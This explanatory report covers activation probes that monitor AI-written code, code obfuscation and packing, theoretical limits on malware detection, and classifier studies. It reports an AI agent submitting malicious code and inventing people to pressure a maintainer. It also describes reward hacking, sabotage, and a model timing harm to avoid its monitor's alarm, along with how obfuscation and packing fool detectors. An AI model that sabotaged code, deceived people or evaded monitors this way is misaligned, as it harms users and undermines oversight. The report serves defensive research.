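# Activation monitors of AI-written code and deliberate obfuscation

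## What activation monitors read and what obfuscation changes

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state while the model works. It raises an alarm when that state resembles the states associated with harmful examples in its training data. For a model that writes software, the harm is bad code, such as a program that steals data or a change to a company's systems that quietly works against the person who asked for it. Most existing checks look at the code itself. Malware writers have long responded with obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to read or analyse. An activation monitor depends less directly on how the finished code looks, so it might withstand obfuscation better than these checks do. But it is also much simpler than the model it reads, so it might do worse.

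Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. Montoro (2026) notes in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the filing does not define a contribution. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

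### How a probe works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In code, a token may be a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable's name. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe takes these activations as input and outputs a score for a label, such as "malicious".

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the standard construction. Pick one layer, usually near the middle of the model. Let x be the list of activations for one token at that layer, and let w be a list of weights of the same length. The probe's score for the token is

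w·x + b

which means: multiply each activation by its weight, add up the results, and add a constant b. To find w and b, developers run labelled examples through the model, save the activations, and adjust the weights until bad examples tend to score high and harmless ones low. The language model itself stays as it was. Some probes put a small neural network in place of the weighted sum, or take in several layers at once.

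A program may have thousands of tokens, so their scores have to be combined into one, a step called pooling. The choice of pooling method matters a good deal for code. If 20 tokens in a 2,000-token file do something malicious and score +5, and the rest score −1, the mean is −0.94, almost the same as the −1 for a clean file, while the maximum is +5. But with the maximum, one stray token in a harmless file can cause a false alarm, and a longer file has more tokens that might stray.

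Researchers mostly pool token scores by taking the maximum or something close to it, with some protection against outliers. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, tried four kinds of pooling on five models and kept the one that did best for each on held-out training data. The plain maximum won for four models, and the maximum over a sliding window of 16 tokens won for the fifth. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, average the eight highest token scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe that smooths its score over neighbouring tokens as the model's answer streams, so that only a run of suspicious tokens counts. Very long inputs need more elaborate designs.

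The last step is a threshold. If the pooled score exceeds it, the monitor raises an alarm.

Running the probe adds little computation, because the model already computes the activations as it writes. Jiang and colleagues timed one of their probes at about 3 milliseconds, against about 36 for asking the same model to judge the work. However, w picks out whatever separated the two sets of training examples, and much of that may be vocabulary rather than malice. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A probe on code that relied on names and comments in the same way would be easy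 to evade by changing them.

### Alarms, misses and rare events

At a given threshold, a monitor's recall is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Many papers instead report AUROC, which covers all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half, so guessing gives 50%.

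Monitors with similar AUROCs can differ greatly in how much bad behavior they catch at a low false positive rate. In *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), AI agents worked on office and programming tasks while pursuing a hidden side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of scenarios, and the best language model that judged only the agents' actions reached 97.7%. But with thresholds that allowed 1% false positives, one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than Kimi K3, an open-weight language model, did when monitoring the same agent. The researchers set each threshold on the test data, which a company monitoring live traffic could not do.

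When sabotage is rare, even a 1% false positive rate means that most alarms are false. Suppose that 1 code change in 10,000 contains sabotage, and that a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It would flag about 100 of the 9,999 harmless changes, so there would be a little over 100 false alarms for each true one, and somebody would have to read them all. Perfect recall would barely change this ratio, but a false positive rate of 0.01% would bring it down to about one to one.

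The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the evidence on the real figure is thin. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. In the July 2026 test, AISI found unsanctioned actions against outside people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. If bad cases were that common, the monitor in the example would give about eight true alarms for each false one. Bad cases are usually common in experiments too, and make up about a fifth of the test cases in Jiang and colleagues' study. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on how rare bad cases are, but the share of false alarms among those people must review depends heavily on it.

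The actual false positive rate may be higher than 1%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a threshold that gives 1% false positives on one dataset can give a very different rate on another. If obfuscation lowers the scores of bad code, the operator can lower the threshold to catch it again, but this produces more false alarms.

### Checks on the code itself

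Output-based checks need no access to any model's internals. The oldest kinds predate language models entirely.

A static analyser checks a program's text, without running it, for known bad patterns or for where data can flow. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, used the analyser Semgrep on code that people committed. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written by humans alone. Static analysers are consistent and fast, but they find only what their rules describe. Wiryadi also cites work in which they raised many false alarms even on small hand-made test programs.

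Antivirus engines compare a file's bytes with signatures of known malware, and often also use a learned classifier. A sandbox runs the program in isolation and records what it does, such as which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. The code's appearance matters much less in a sandbox, since a disguised program must still do its work. A sandbox misses behaviour that does not occur during the trial run. An isolated environment also helped in the July incident, when, according to AISI, a member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code opened it inside one.

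The newest output-based check asks a language model for a verdict on the code. The model can handle code that no rule anticipated and compare it with the task. This check also costs the most to run, and its answers may depend on surface details. Wiryadi cites an experiment on GPT-4 and PaLM 2, two models from 2023, in which trivial rewrites such as renaming a variable flipped the answer in 17% to 26% of cases. Current models are far stronger, so those figures are weak evidence of how a good reviewer would do today.

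### Three different targets

Studies of "bad code" differ in what they mean by it, and a result for one meaning often fails to carry over to another.

Unintended vulnerabilities are by far the most common. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 105 programming tasks built around real historical flaws. The best combination of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time. In the case of malicious code on request, a user wants an attack tool and the model writes it. Kramár and colleagues built their probes against this kind of misuse, and those probes read the user's request, not the code the model writes in response. In sabotage, the model itself works against the user while appearing to do the task.

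This difference affects what a probe could find. When a user asks for malware, the purpose is stated in the conversation or can often be inferred from it, and the model's activations will probably reflect it. A model that sabotages code on purpose must somehow keep track of its aim to carry it out. An honest mistake may leave no trace, because a model that does not recognise a flaw has no knowledge of it to represent. The boundary is not always sharp, though, because a model can make a mistake that it is able to recognise. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents often identified the vulnerabilities in their own code when asked to review it. They had the relevant knowledge, but a monitor reading their activations during writing could detect it only if it was active at that point.

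Probe results for vulnerabilities and sabotage are not directly comparable because the tests differ. Wiryadi's probes scored a vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61% to 67% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The two versions may differ by only a line or two, and Wiryadi tested only on types of flaw that were absent from training. Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC near 99% for distinguishing steps toward a hidden side task from ordinary work, but they had instructed the agents to do the side task. Their probes may partly be detecting the effect of that instruction on the model's activations. A model that sabotaged its work without being told to would have no such instruction in its context.

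The labels used to train a probe can change what it detects without anyone noticing. Jiang and colleagues studied reward hacking, a behaviour related to sabotage in which a coding agent cheats on its tests, for instance by deleting a failing test. They trained the same kinds of probe twice, once to recognise any attempt to cheat and once to recognise only successful attempts. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, the probes trained on all attempts detected attempts with an AUROC between 0.96 and 1.00. The probes trained only on successes scored between 0.13 and 0.65 on the same task, mostly worse than chance, because their training data labelled every failed attempt as harmless.

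### The writer's activations and the reviewer's

A probe can sit on the writer model, which produces the code, or on a reviewer model, which reads the code afterwards.

The choice usually depends on who has access to the model's activations. A laboratory can read those of its own models, but its customers generally cannot, and Wiryadi points out that the most widely used coding agents run on models whose internals are closed. Wiryadi's solution is to run a second, open model over the finished code and probe that model's activations. The maintainer in the July incident had no more access than a customer. He or she could read the proposed change and the comments around it, but not the activations Mythos 5 produced while writing them.

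A reviewer that sees only the text also has less information than a monitor that reads the writer's activations. The same flawed line can come from an honest mistake or from a model that knew the line was flawed. The reviewer must give identical text the same score in both cases, but the writer's activations can differ. Hollinsworth and colleagues demonstrated this with lies instead of code. Two specially trained models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one model and false for the other, and a probe on the models' own activations separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 99.5%.

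In an intermediate approach, the writer model rereads its own finished files and a probe scores that second reading. On undisguised code, Jiang and colleagues found that a probe on the states from the original writing reached an AUROC of 0.987, while one on the second reading reached 0.998 but took roughly ten times as long. However, a model that rereads its files is exposed, as a reviewer would be, to any changes made to them since they were written.

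### Disguise after writing and disguise during writing

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, define obfuscation as a transformation T that turns a program P into a program T(P) with the same observable behaviour and a different form. Renaming is the simplest case. These two functions do exactly the same thing:

```python
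def average_price(prices):
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)

def f7(a):
    return sum(a) / len(a)
```

A reader can tell what the first does from its name, but has to work out what the second does from its arithmetic. Restructuring goes further and changes how the program is organized, for example by splitting up data or rearranging the order in which steps appear in the code. Translation rewrites some or all of the program in another programming language. Packing compresses or encrypts the program so that its real code appears only when it runs, which leaves a reader of the file with almost nothing to judge. Li and colleagues sort 19 techniques by whether they alter a program's layout, data or control flow. Their scheme does not include packing, and its most extreme technique turns the program into instructions for a purpose-built interpreter. They also note that companies obfuscate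 their own code to protect it from copying, so flagging everything that looks obfuscated would catch plenty of legitimate software.

How the monitors compare depends on when the code is obfuscated. A writer model's activations at any token depend only on the text up to that token, which Jiang and colleagues stress in explaining why they can score a program before it is finished. If a person or a tool turns P into T(P) after the model has written P, the change cannot alter those activations, and a monitor that was running during writing has already scored the plain version. This is true regardless of the probe's quality. A reviewer model, however, computes its activations from T(P), so later obfuscation can affect a probe on the reviewer, just as it can affect a static analyser or a language model asked for a verdict. The probe may handle it better or worse than they do.

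The writer's exemption applies only if someone was monitoring the model that wrote the code and the probe would have caught the unobfuscated version. The first condition rules out code from people and from unmonitored models, such as open models run at home. An agent can also write a program and then run an obfuscation tool on it. The monitor still covers the writing of the original and the command that starts the tool, but if the agent later reads the output, the new activations come from obfuscated text.

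It is much less clear whether a monitor works when the model writes obfuscated code directly, without ever producing a plain version, because the model's tokens and activations are then different. The monitor may still work, since the model has to keep track of what the program does in order to write a working obfuscated version, and the request or plan behind it may still be in the context. But a probe trained on ordinary code may fail because these activations are unlike any in its training data. Determining which effect is larger requires empirical evidence.

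An experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that a disguise that defeats a check on the text can leave the signal in the activations mostly intact. They trained a coding model with a lower reward whenever a detector that only counts words suspected cheating. By step 240, the detector missed 339 of the model's 344 shortcuts, and the cheating code had largely lost its comments. A probe on the model's activations, which played no part in the training, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. However, the disguise was mild. The model also did not learn to evade a simple classifier on 22 structural features of the code and tests when the researchers used that as the penalty instead. The result is therefore stronger evidence against word counting than for probes, and the researchers did not test attacks aimed at the probe.

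## What theory says about recognising malicious code

Computability theory and cryptography both bear on whether a detector can recognise disguised malicious code. Computability theory, the study of what programs can compute at all, shows that every detector of malicious programs makes errors. Cryptography shows how much an ideal disguise could hide from a detector with limited computing time. Both fields mostly treat a detector as something that receives a finished program and classifies it, which describes a static analyser or a reviewer model better than a monitor on the model that wrote the code.

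### Why every detector makes errors

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Could some program D take any program as input and always answer correctly whether it is a virus? Suppose D exists. Then someone can write a program P that runs D on P itself:

```
program P:
    if D(P) returns "virus":
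        stop
    else:
        infect another program
```

If D returns "virus", P stops without infecting anything, so P is not a virus. If D returns "not a virus", P infects another program, so P is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, and it also fails if it never returns an answer. This holds however D works, whether D is a list of signatures or a language model with a probe attached, as long as its only input is the program.

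Cohen used the same trick to show that no program can always decide whether two programs are equivalent, even when both are versions of one virus. Recognising an obfuscated program as a variant of a known one is a problem of this kind. Watching a program's behaviour does not avoid the problem either. Cohen's example is a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. It meets the definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, which it does only on particular inputs. To predict this behaviour, a detector would have to judge the inputs by reading them.

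Rice's theorem is more general and covers any property of what a program computes. An algorithm can decide such a property for all programs only if the property is trivial, meaning that every program has it or none does (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, 2010). Sending the user's passwords to a stranger is not a trivial property, so no algorithm can detect it perfectly. To see why, we can take any program M and build a new program that first runs M in isolation and then sends the passwords. The new program sends them only if M finishes. A perfect detector would therefore reveal whether M ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that for every M.

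Cohen's result does not simply follow from Rice's, because being a virus can depend on a program's own text. Under the formal definition that Chess and White (2000) use in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, a program that outputs an exact copy of itself is a virus, but a different program that computes the same thing is not. Neither this definition nor Cohen's mentions harm, and Cohen describes a virus that asks permission to compress the user's files and saves over half the space they take up.

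Cohen also wrote that, for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it. This holds for a virus with a fixed form, but Chess and White found an exception among viruses whose copies differ from one another. One routine in their virus can turn into any program in the next copy. For every detector, some possible copy therefore contains that detector, runs it on itself and spreads only if the verdict is "clean". Cohen had shown that every detector gets some virus wrong, but Chess and White showed that every detector gets this same virus wrong, even if the detector's designer has a sample of the virus and understands it completely. Their result holds even if mistaking one virus for another does not count as an error.

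Chess and White thought the practical impact was small, and they were probably right. A detector could flag everything built like their virus, which would catch every copy that spreads and raise false alarms only on programs that nobody has on a computer. They wrote that users want a detector that catches all the viable copies and almost never flags the innocent programs people actually have. Cohen was also willing to accept some false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch many others. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, instead proposed a notion of risk assessment that an algorithm can decide for a large class of program behaviours.

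Real computers are also finite, so in principle a detector could try every input. But a program that takes only 64 bits of input, or eight characters of text, has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. For real programs, the question is therefore mostly how much computation detection needs, which is the subject of the cryptographic results.

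### How much an ideal disguise could hide

In a paper that first appeared in 2001, Barak and colleagues considered an ideal obfuscator, which would turn a program into a "virtual black box". Someone with the obfuscated code could efficiently compute only what they could also compute by running the program on inputs of their choice. They proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

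The proof relies on programs that reveal a secret when run on their own code. In a simplified version, a program contains two long secret numbers, a and b. In its first mode, it returns b if the input is a, and 0 otherwise. In its second mode, it takes another program as input, runs it on a, and reveals a further secret if the result is b. Someone who can only query the program will almost certainly never guess a, and so learns nothing. But someone who has the code, however scrambled, can run the second mode on the code for the first and get the further secret. The full proof is more complicated, partly because it must handle programs that accept only inputs shorter than their own code.

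This is modest comfort for a defender. Some programs leak a secret under any disguise, but the paper calls its counterexample somewhat contrived, and nothing in the proof implies that malware resembles those programs. Amit Sahai, one of the seven authors, said in Communications of the ACM's *Better Security Through Obfuscation* that the research community had overinterpreted the result, since many common forms of software might still allow black-box obfuscation. The contrived programs do show that reading code can reveal more than running it. Barak and colleagues considered the conjecture that any property of a program's behaviour that is feasible to determine from the code is also feasible to determine by running it. Their programs refute a version of the conjecture limited to special collections of programs, but the general version remains open in the paper.

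The same paper defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, illustrate the idea with the formula (x + y)^16 − (x − y)^16 and its expanded form, a sum of eight terms. Both compute the same thing, and the obfuscated code should not reveal which one the programmer wrote. The guarantee covers how a program works, but anyone who runs the program can still see what it does. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a proof by Goldwasser and Rothblum that, for efficient obfuscators, this goal is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation, so no efficient obfuscator can offer more in general.

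If malware writers had such a tool, names, comments and program structure would not help a detector. A sandbox would still expose malware that did its damage on ordinary inputs, but malware that waited for a secret trigger would be much harder to find. A standard cryptographic argument shows why. Under common assumptions, a programmer can write a check that passes only on a secret input and that nobody can efficiently distinguish from a check that never passes. A program whose harmful code runs only if the second check passes behaves the same as a harmless program, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. The program with the secret trigger is therefore also indistinguishable from the harmless one. On a mixture of such programs, any efficient detector that saw only the code would flag harmful and harmless ones at practically the same rate, for an AUROC of about 50%.

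This limit is stronger than Cohen's in one way, because it applies to the average program in the mixture and not just to one awkward case. An operator could still refuse every program in this form, including legitimate ones. In 2025, Ball and co-authors proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that filters outside a language model face similar computational limits.

### What the ideal disguise costs

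Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction of indistinguishability obfuscation whose security rests on well-studied mathematical problems. They assumed that four such problems are hard, and by 2022 they needed only three. Earlier constructions had relied on newer assumptions, many of which turned out to be false. A quantum computer could break the 2022 version in a feasible amount of time. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, it is still unknown whether any indistinguishability obfuscation can resist quantum computers.

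The construction is far too slow to use. Sahai told Communications of the ACM that its overhead was too high even to estimate. For comparison, the article cites a 2016 estimate for an older method that researchers now consider insecure. Obfuscating a program that only recognises a single 80-bit input would have taken more than 10 gigabytes of memory, and the obfuscated program would have taken three minutes to run. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) puts the running time of the provably secure schemes above λ^10, where λ measures the level of security and is usually 100 or 120. When λ is 100, the running time is therefore above 10^20.

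Faster schemes exist, but they rest on less tested assumptions. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate in *Diamond iO* that they made one step of the process at least 2^118 times faster, a factor of about 3 × 10^35. A different step now accounts for nearly all the running time, and their abstract, revised in June 2026, still describes this kind of obfuscation as far from practical. In July, Buterin agreed in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that the scheme was infeasible, but thought a few more optimisations might make it usable for a few purposes. PSE's *Machina iO*, the 2026 roadmap of a group working on such schemes, includes the goal of obfuscating programs with at least 64 bits of input, which is tiny by the standards of real malware. Efficiency could improve quickly, though. Boaz Barak told Communications of the ACM that other cryptographic tools began extremely inefficient and then improved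 by 20 or so orders of magnitude.

The obfuscation that malware writers use comes with no such guarantee. Jain and colleagues report that in a 2021 contest for practical obfuscation methods, attackers broke all 97 entries before the contest ended. Obfuscation that is weak by cryptographic standards may still fool a scanner, because a scanner has to judge thousands of files and can put far less effort into each one than experts can put into a single program.

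### What the theorems leave open for activation monitors

Cohen's and Rice's results rule out a detector that classifies every possible program correctly, but they don't limit how well a detector can do on the programs people actually write. Both theorems are consistent with a detector that misses one real malicious program in a million and with one that misses half of them. Only tests can show how often a given monitor misses malicious code, and the results depend on how hard the malware's author tries to evade detection. Cohen warned that an attacker who knows a detector's threshold can write a virus that stays within it.

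Cohen's argument applies to a probe on a reviewer model exactly as it applies to an antivirus engine, because the reviewer, the probe and the threshold together form a single program that takes code as input and returns a verdict. Any advantage the probe has over other checks has to come from better performance on realistic code.

A monitor on the writer model can give the same finished program different scores, depending on how the model came to write it. Cohen's program P defeats D by running D on P's own text, but P's text does not determine the activations this monitor reads. Deciding whether a program will ever do harm may also require following its execution indefinitely. The monitor is instead used to detect whether the model was working toward harm, which concerns a finite computation that has already happened. Even ideal obfuscation would not change that computation if it were applied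 after the program was written.

The old problem can return in at least two ways. First, if the model merely copies code that someone gave it, its activations depend on that code and the text around it. With the surrounding text fixed, the model and monitor together are again a detector whose input is a program. Second, a model that could predict its monitor's score could behave like P, writing harmful code only when it expected no alarm. The theorems do not establish how capable a model would have to be to do this.

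A monitor on the model writing the code is also limited, because it can detect only what that model represents. This has not been proved, though one step of the argument is simple mathematics. A probe's score depends only on the activations, so if harmful and harmless cases produce the same distribution of activations, any probe will flag both at the same rate, whatever the threshold. The argument also assumes that harm the model does not recognise leaves the activations unchanged, which is uncertain.

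In some cases, whether a program is malicious plausibly depends only on what the user does with it later. Suppose a user asks for a program to control computers remotely and says it is for a company's support staff, but plans to install it secretly on other people's machines. An honest user could make the identical request and get the identical code, and the model would have the same activations in both cases. Neither an activation monitor nor a check on the code could then tell the two users apart.

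The argument is weaker for unintended flaws. Activations carry information about the text itself as well as how the model interprets it, so a probe might learn to recognise a flawed pattern that the model doesn't represent as a flaw. Wiryadi's above-chance results on unfamiliar types of vulnerability could come from such patterns or from the model partly representing the vulnerabilities as flaws.

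## Tests of malware classifiers on packed programs

The theorems on obfuscation do not establish how well a detector works on real programs. Malware researchers have measured this for packing, on hundreds of thousands of files. Their classifiers are trained on labelled examples, as probes are, but take properties of the file as input instead of a language model's activations.

A packed program includes a short piece of ordinary code, the stub, that restores the hidden original in memory when the program starts. A static analyser can read little besides the stub. Many published classifiers built on static analysis still did well on collections full of packed malware, and some researchers suspected that they were only detecting packing. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) notes that a classifier can easily learn to treat packing as malicious, because most of the packed files in its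 training data are malware. A classifier that does this will misclassify legitimate programs that companies have packed.

### The same programs under ten packers

Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, tested the suspicion on 392,168 Windows programs. An antivirus vendor or a public research collection had gathered 50,724 of them from real use, or "from the wild". These were 33,681 packed malicious programs, 12,647 packed harmless ones and 4,396 unpacked harmless ones. The researchers discarded any program on which their three sources of labels disagreed.

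The researchers made the other 341,444 files, the laboratory set, by running the wild programs through nine existing packers and one of their own. Not every packer worked on every program, but the set still contains many programs, both harmless and malicious, in several packed versions. The researchers also knew which packer had produced each file, which often can't be established for files from the wild. When they compared the packed programs with the originals, 94.56% behaved the same way.

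From each file they extracted 56,543 features in nine families, none of which requires running the program:

- fields in the file's header
- the layout of its sections
- the libraries it loads
- the functions it uses from those libraries
- the "Rich header", a record that Microsoft's build tools leave in a file
- short sequences of bytes
- short sequences of instructions
- readable strings
- the file's size and its entropy, a measure of how random its bytes look

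The main results come from a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A neural network and other methods gave similar results.

### Learning the packer instead of the behaviour

The researchers first trained a classifier on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs. On new files of the same two kinds, it had a false positive rate of 2.64% and a false negative rate of 3.82%. On packed harmless programs, its false positive rate was 23.40%. In the laboratory set, a classifier trained without any packed harmless files flagged 99.76% of such files as malware.

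Their most revealing test divided the nine packers into "good" and "bad" ones. They packed the harmless training programs with the four "good" packers and the malicious ones with the five "bad" packers, then swapped the two groups of packers for the test. Across all the ways of dividing up the packers, accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.57%, where guessing would have given about 50%. Accuracy so far below chance means that the classifier had learned to label programs by their packers.

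This rule is also easy to learn. When the researchers trained a classifier only to name the packer, it reached 99.99% precision and recall for each of the nine packers.

Detecting packing is a different task from detecting malware, but it is useful because an antivirus engine can use the result to decide which files to unpack before judging them. Alkhateeb, Ghorbani and Habibi Lashkari (2025), in *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations*, turned files into greyscale images, one pixel per byte, and trained neural networks that separated packed from unpacked files with about 96% accuracy. Despite the title, the networks do not separate malware from harmless software, as the paper explains. Training a malware classifier on the same files would also be risky, because the harmless files come from 26 packers and the malicious ones from only six, so 20 packers appear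 only on harmless files. The classifier could learn to label any file from those 20 packers as harmless, much as in the test with good and bad packers.

### What packing leaves behind

The classifier could still distinguish most malicious packed files from harmless ones. Aghakhani and colleagues also trained it on harmless and malicious files spread evenly over the same nine packers. With no unpacked files in the training set, the false positive rate was 12.24% and the false negative rate 11.16%. When they trained and tested on one packer at a time, false positive rates ranged from 3.54% to 9.93% and false negative rates from 2.70% to 8.85%. These error rates are low given that packing hid most of the code, but they are still high for daily use. On a computer with 1,000 harmless packed programs, a 12% false positive rate would mean about 120 false alarms.

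The classifier could do this because packers leave parts of a file intact. UPX, a popular free packer, keeps one imported function from each library that the original program used. Themida, a commercial packer, keeps the Rich header, which alone was enough to classify files packed with Themida with 89.03% accuracy. But such remnants may have little to do with what a program does. The size of a program's initialised data was one of the most useful clues, yet malware had more of it than harmless software under five of the packers and less under three others.

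In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (2023), Dambra, Han and colleagues found more evidence that common packers do not hide malware from a classifier. They collected 67,000 malicious programs, 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 harmless ones. At least 22% of the malware was packed, and the share varied greatly between families. A family's share of packed files had no significant correlation with the classifier's accuracy on that family (0.015, p = 0.51). If packing hid malware, accuracy should have been lower on the heavily packed families.

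The classifier also relied more on short byte sequences and less on instruction sequences when files were packed. Byte sequences accounted for 49% of total feature importance on unpacked files and 62% on packed ones, while instruction sequences fell from 23% to 8%. Dambra and colleagues conclude that the classifier still finds recognisable byte patterns after packing, probably in parts of the file that hold no code.

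Despite this result, the classifier may have partly learned to detect packing. A classifier that flagged every packed file would catch all the packed malware, and a correlation computed only over malware families would not reveal that it also flagged harmless packed files. Checking for this requires the false positive rate on packed harmless files, which the paper does not report. The researchers' tools also recognised only known packers, and the researchers suspect that some of the malware families that were hardest for their classifier use custom packers.

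### Unfamiliar packers and full encryption

Malware authors often write their own packers, so a classifier's performance on packers it wasn't trained on matters more than its performance on familiar ones. Aghakhani and colleagues tested performance on unfamiliar packers by leaving one packer at a time out of training, and by training on one of their two datasets and testing on the other.

| Training files | Test files | False positive rate | False negative rate |
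|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, without the packer tested | Six of the nine packers | 5.16–17.42% | 3.29–4.53% |
| Laboratory, without tElock | tElock | 43.65% | 2.02% |
| Laboratory, without PECompact | PECompact | 47.49% | 2.14% |
| Laboratory, without kkrunchy | kkrunchy | 83.06% | 2.50% |
| Laboratory, all nine packers | Packed files from the wild | 7.27% | 41.84% |
| Wild | Each of the nine packers | 43.41–100% | 0–1.72% |

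The classifier performed well on programs packed with six packers it had not seen in training. It had learned to treat the headers of compressed archives embedded in a program as a sign that the program was harmless. These headers were much more common in harmless programs, and most packers leave them unchanged. Few of the programs that the researchers successfully packed with tElock or PECompact contained such archives, so harmless files looked malicious to the classifier. The packer kkrunchy removes version information, which the classifier also relied on.

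A classifier trained on the laboratory set and tested on the wild one made the opposite error. Its false positive rate stayed low, but it missed about 42% of the malware (41.98% in the paper's introduction, 41.84% in its detailed results). An unfamiliar packer could therefore cause either kind of error, so an operator would not know in advance whether to raise or lower the threshold.

The researchers wrote their own packer to test classifiers when packing leaves almost no trace of the original program. It encrypts the entire program and gives every packed file the same outer parts. A classifier trained and tested on these files still reached 72.67% accuracy, but only because the harmless programs in the collection tended to be larger than the malicious ones, which affected both file size and entropy. When the researchers removed these two features and selected the remaining ones again on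 a balanced set, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

This encryption is a weaker barrier than the ideal obfuscation of cryptographic theory. Each file had to contain its own decryption key for the program to run, so an analyst or an engine could use it to recover the original program. The classifier failed because its features described the encrypted file, which it had no way to decrypt.

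A packed program unpacks itself when it runs in a sandbox, but recording its behaviour there gave classifiers no clear advantage in Dambra and colleagues' tests. A classifier that used this behaviour had a slightly lower overall F1 score (which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct) than one that used static features, at 0.926 against 0.957. It was more accurate on malware from families absent from training (89.8% against 81.5%) but less accurate on another outside set (80.5% against 94.3%). Many programs did too little in the sandbox to leave a full record.

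All these tests used ordinary packing that was not designed to exploit the particular classifier. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried a targeted attack on a classifier they had trained on a balanced mixture. They altered the 2,494 malicious test programs it had detected, without changing what the programs did, and the classifier then classified 2,483 of them as harmless.

### False alarms on packed harmless software

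Commercial antivirus products also mistook harmless packed programs for malware. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with Themida and submitted them to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines. They focused on six engines that, according to their makers or VirusTotal, used machine learning on static features alone. For 553 of the 613 files (90%), at least five of the six engines raised an alarm.

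A larger batch, submitted in February 2019, contained 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files for each packer. The six engines missed between 9% and 34% of the malware, depending on the engine and the packer, and flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless files. For every engine and every packer, the rates at which harmless and malicious files were flagged differed by less than two percentage points, so an alarm on these files gave practically no information about whether a program was malicious. One engine, for example, flagged 81.48% of the harmless files packed with PELock and 81.68% of the malicious ones.

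These figures are almost eight years old, and the products have surely changed. VirusTotal discourages using its results to compare antivirus products, and the researchers did not rank them. But the pattern is so consistent that a few badly tuned engines are unlikely to explain it.

*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) suggests that obfuscation may indicate malware and could be a useful feature. How useful packing is as a clue depends on how many harmless programs are packed. In the vendor data that Aghakhani and colleagues examined, about 75% of malware was packed, as was up to 50% of harmless software. At those rates, packing multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by only 1.5. If 1 program in 10,000 is malicious, the chance for a packed program is about 1.5 in 10,000. They also cite a study of 3 million downloads in 2014 in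 which 58% of malicious files and 54% of harmless ones used known packers, which would barely change the odds.

False alarms can also end up in the training data for later classifiers. Many researchers take their labels from the engines on VirusTotal, for example by majority vote. If those engines flag harmless packed software, it enters the training set as malware, and the new classifier learns to repeat the error. The error would then count as a correct answer on a test set labelled the same way.

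### Classifiers from 2025 and 2026

Newer work suggests that adding packed harmless files to the training data removes one shortcut but leaves others. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained a neural network on six mixtures of files from Aghakhani and colleagues' wild set. Each mixture was half packed malware and half harmless software, and the packed share of the harmless half ranged from none to all. They then identified the most important features using TRUSTEE, a tool that builds a small decision tree to imitate a trained classifier, and inspected the files by hand to see what those features were.

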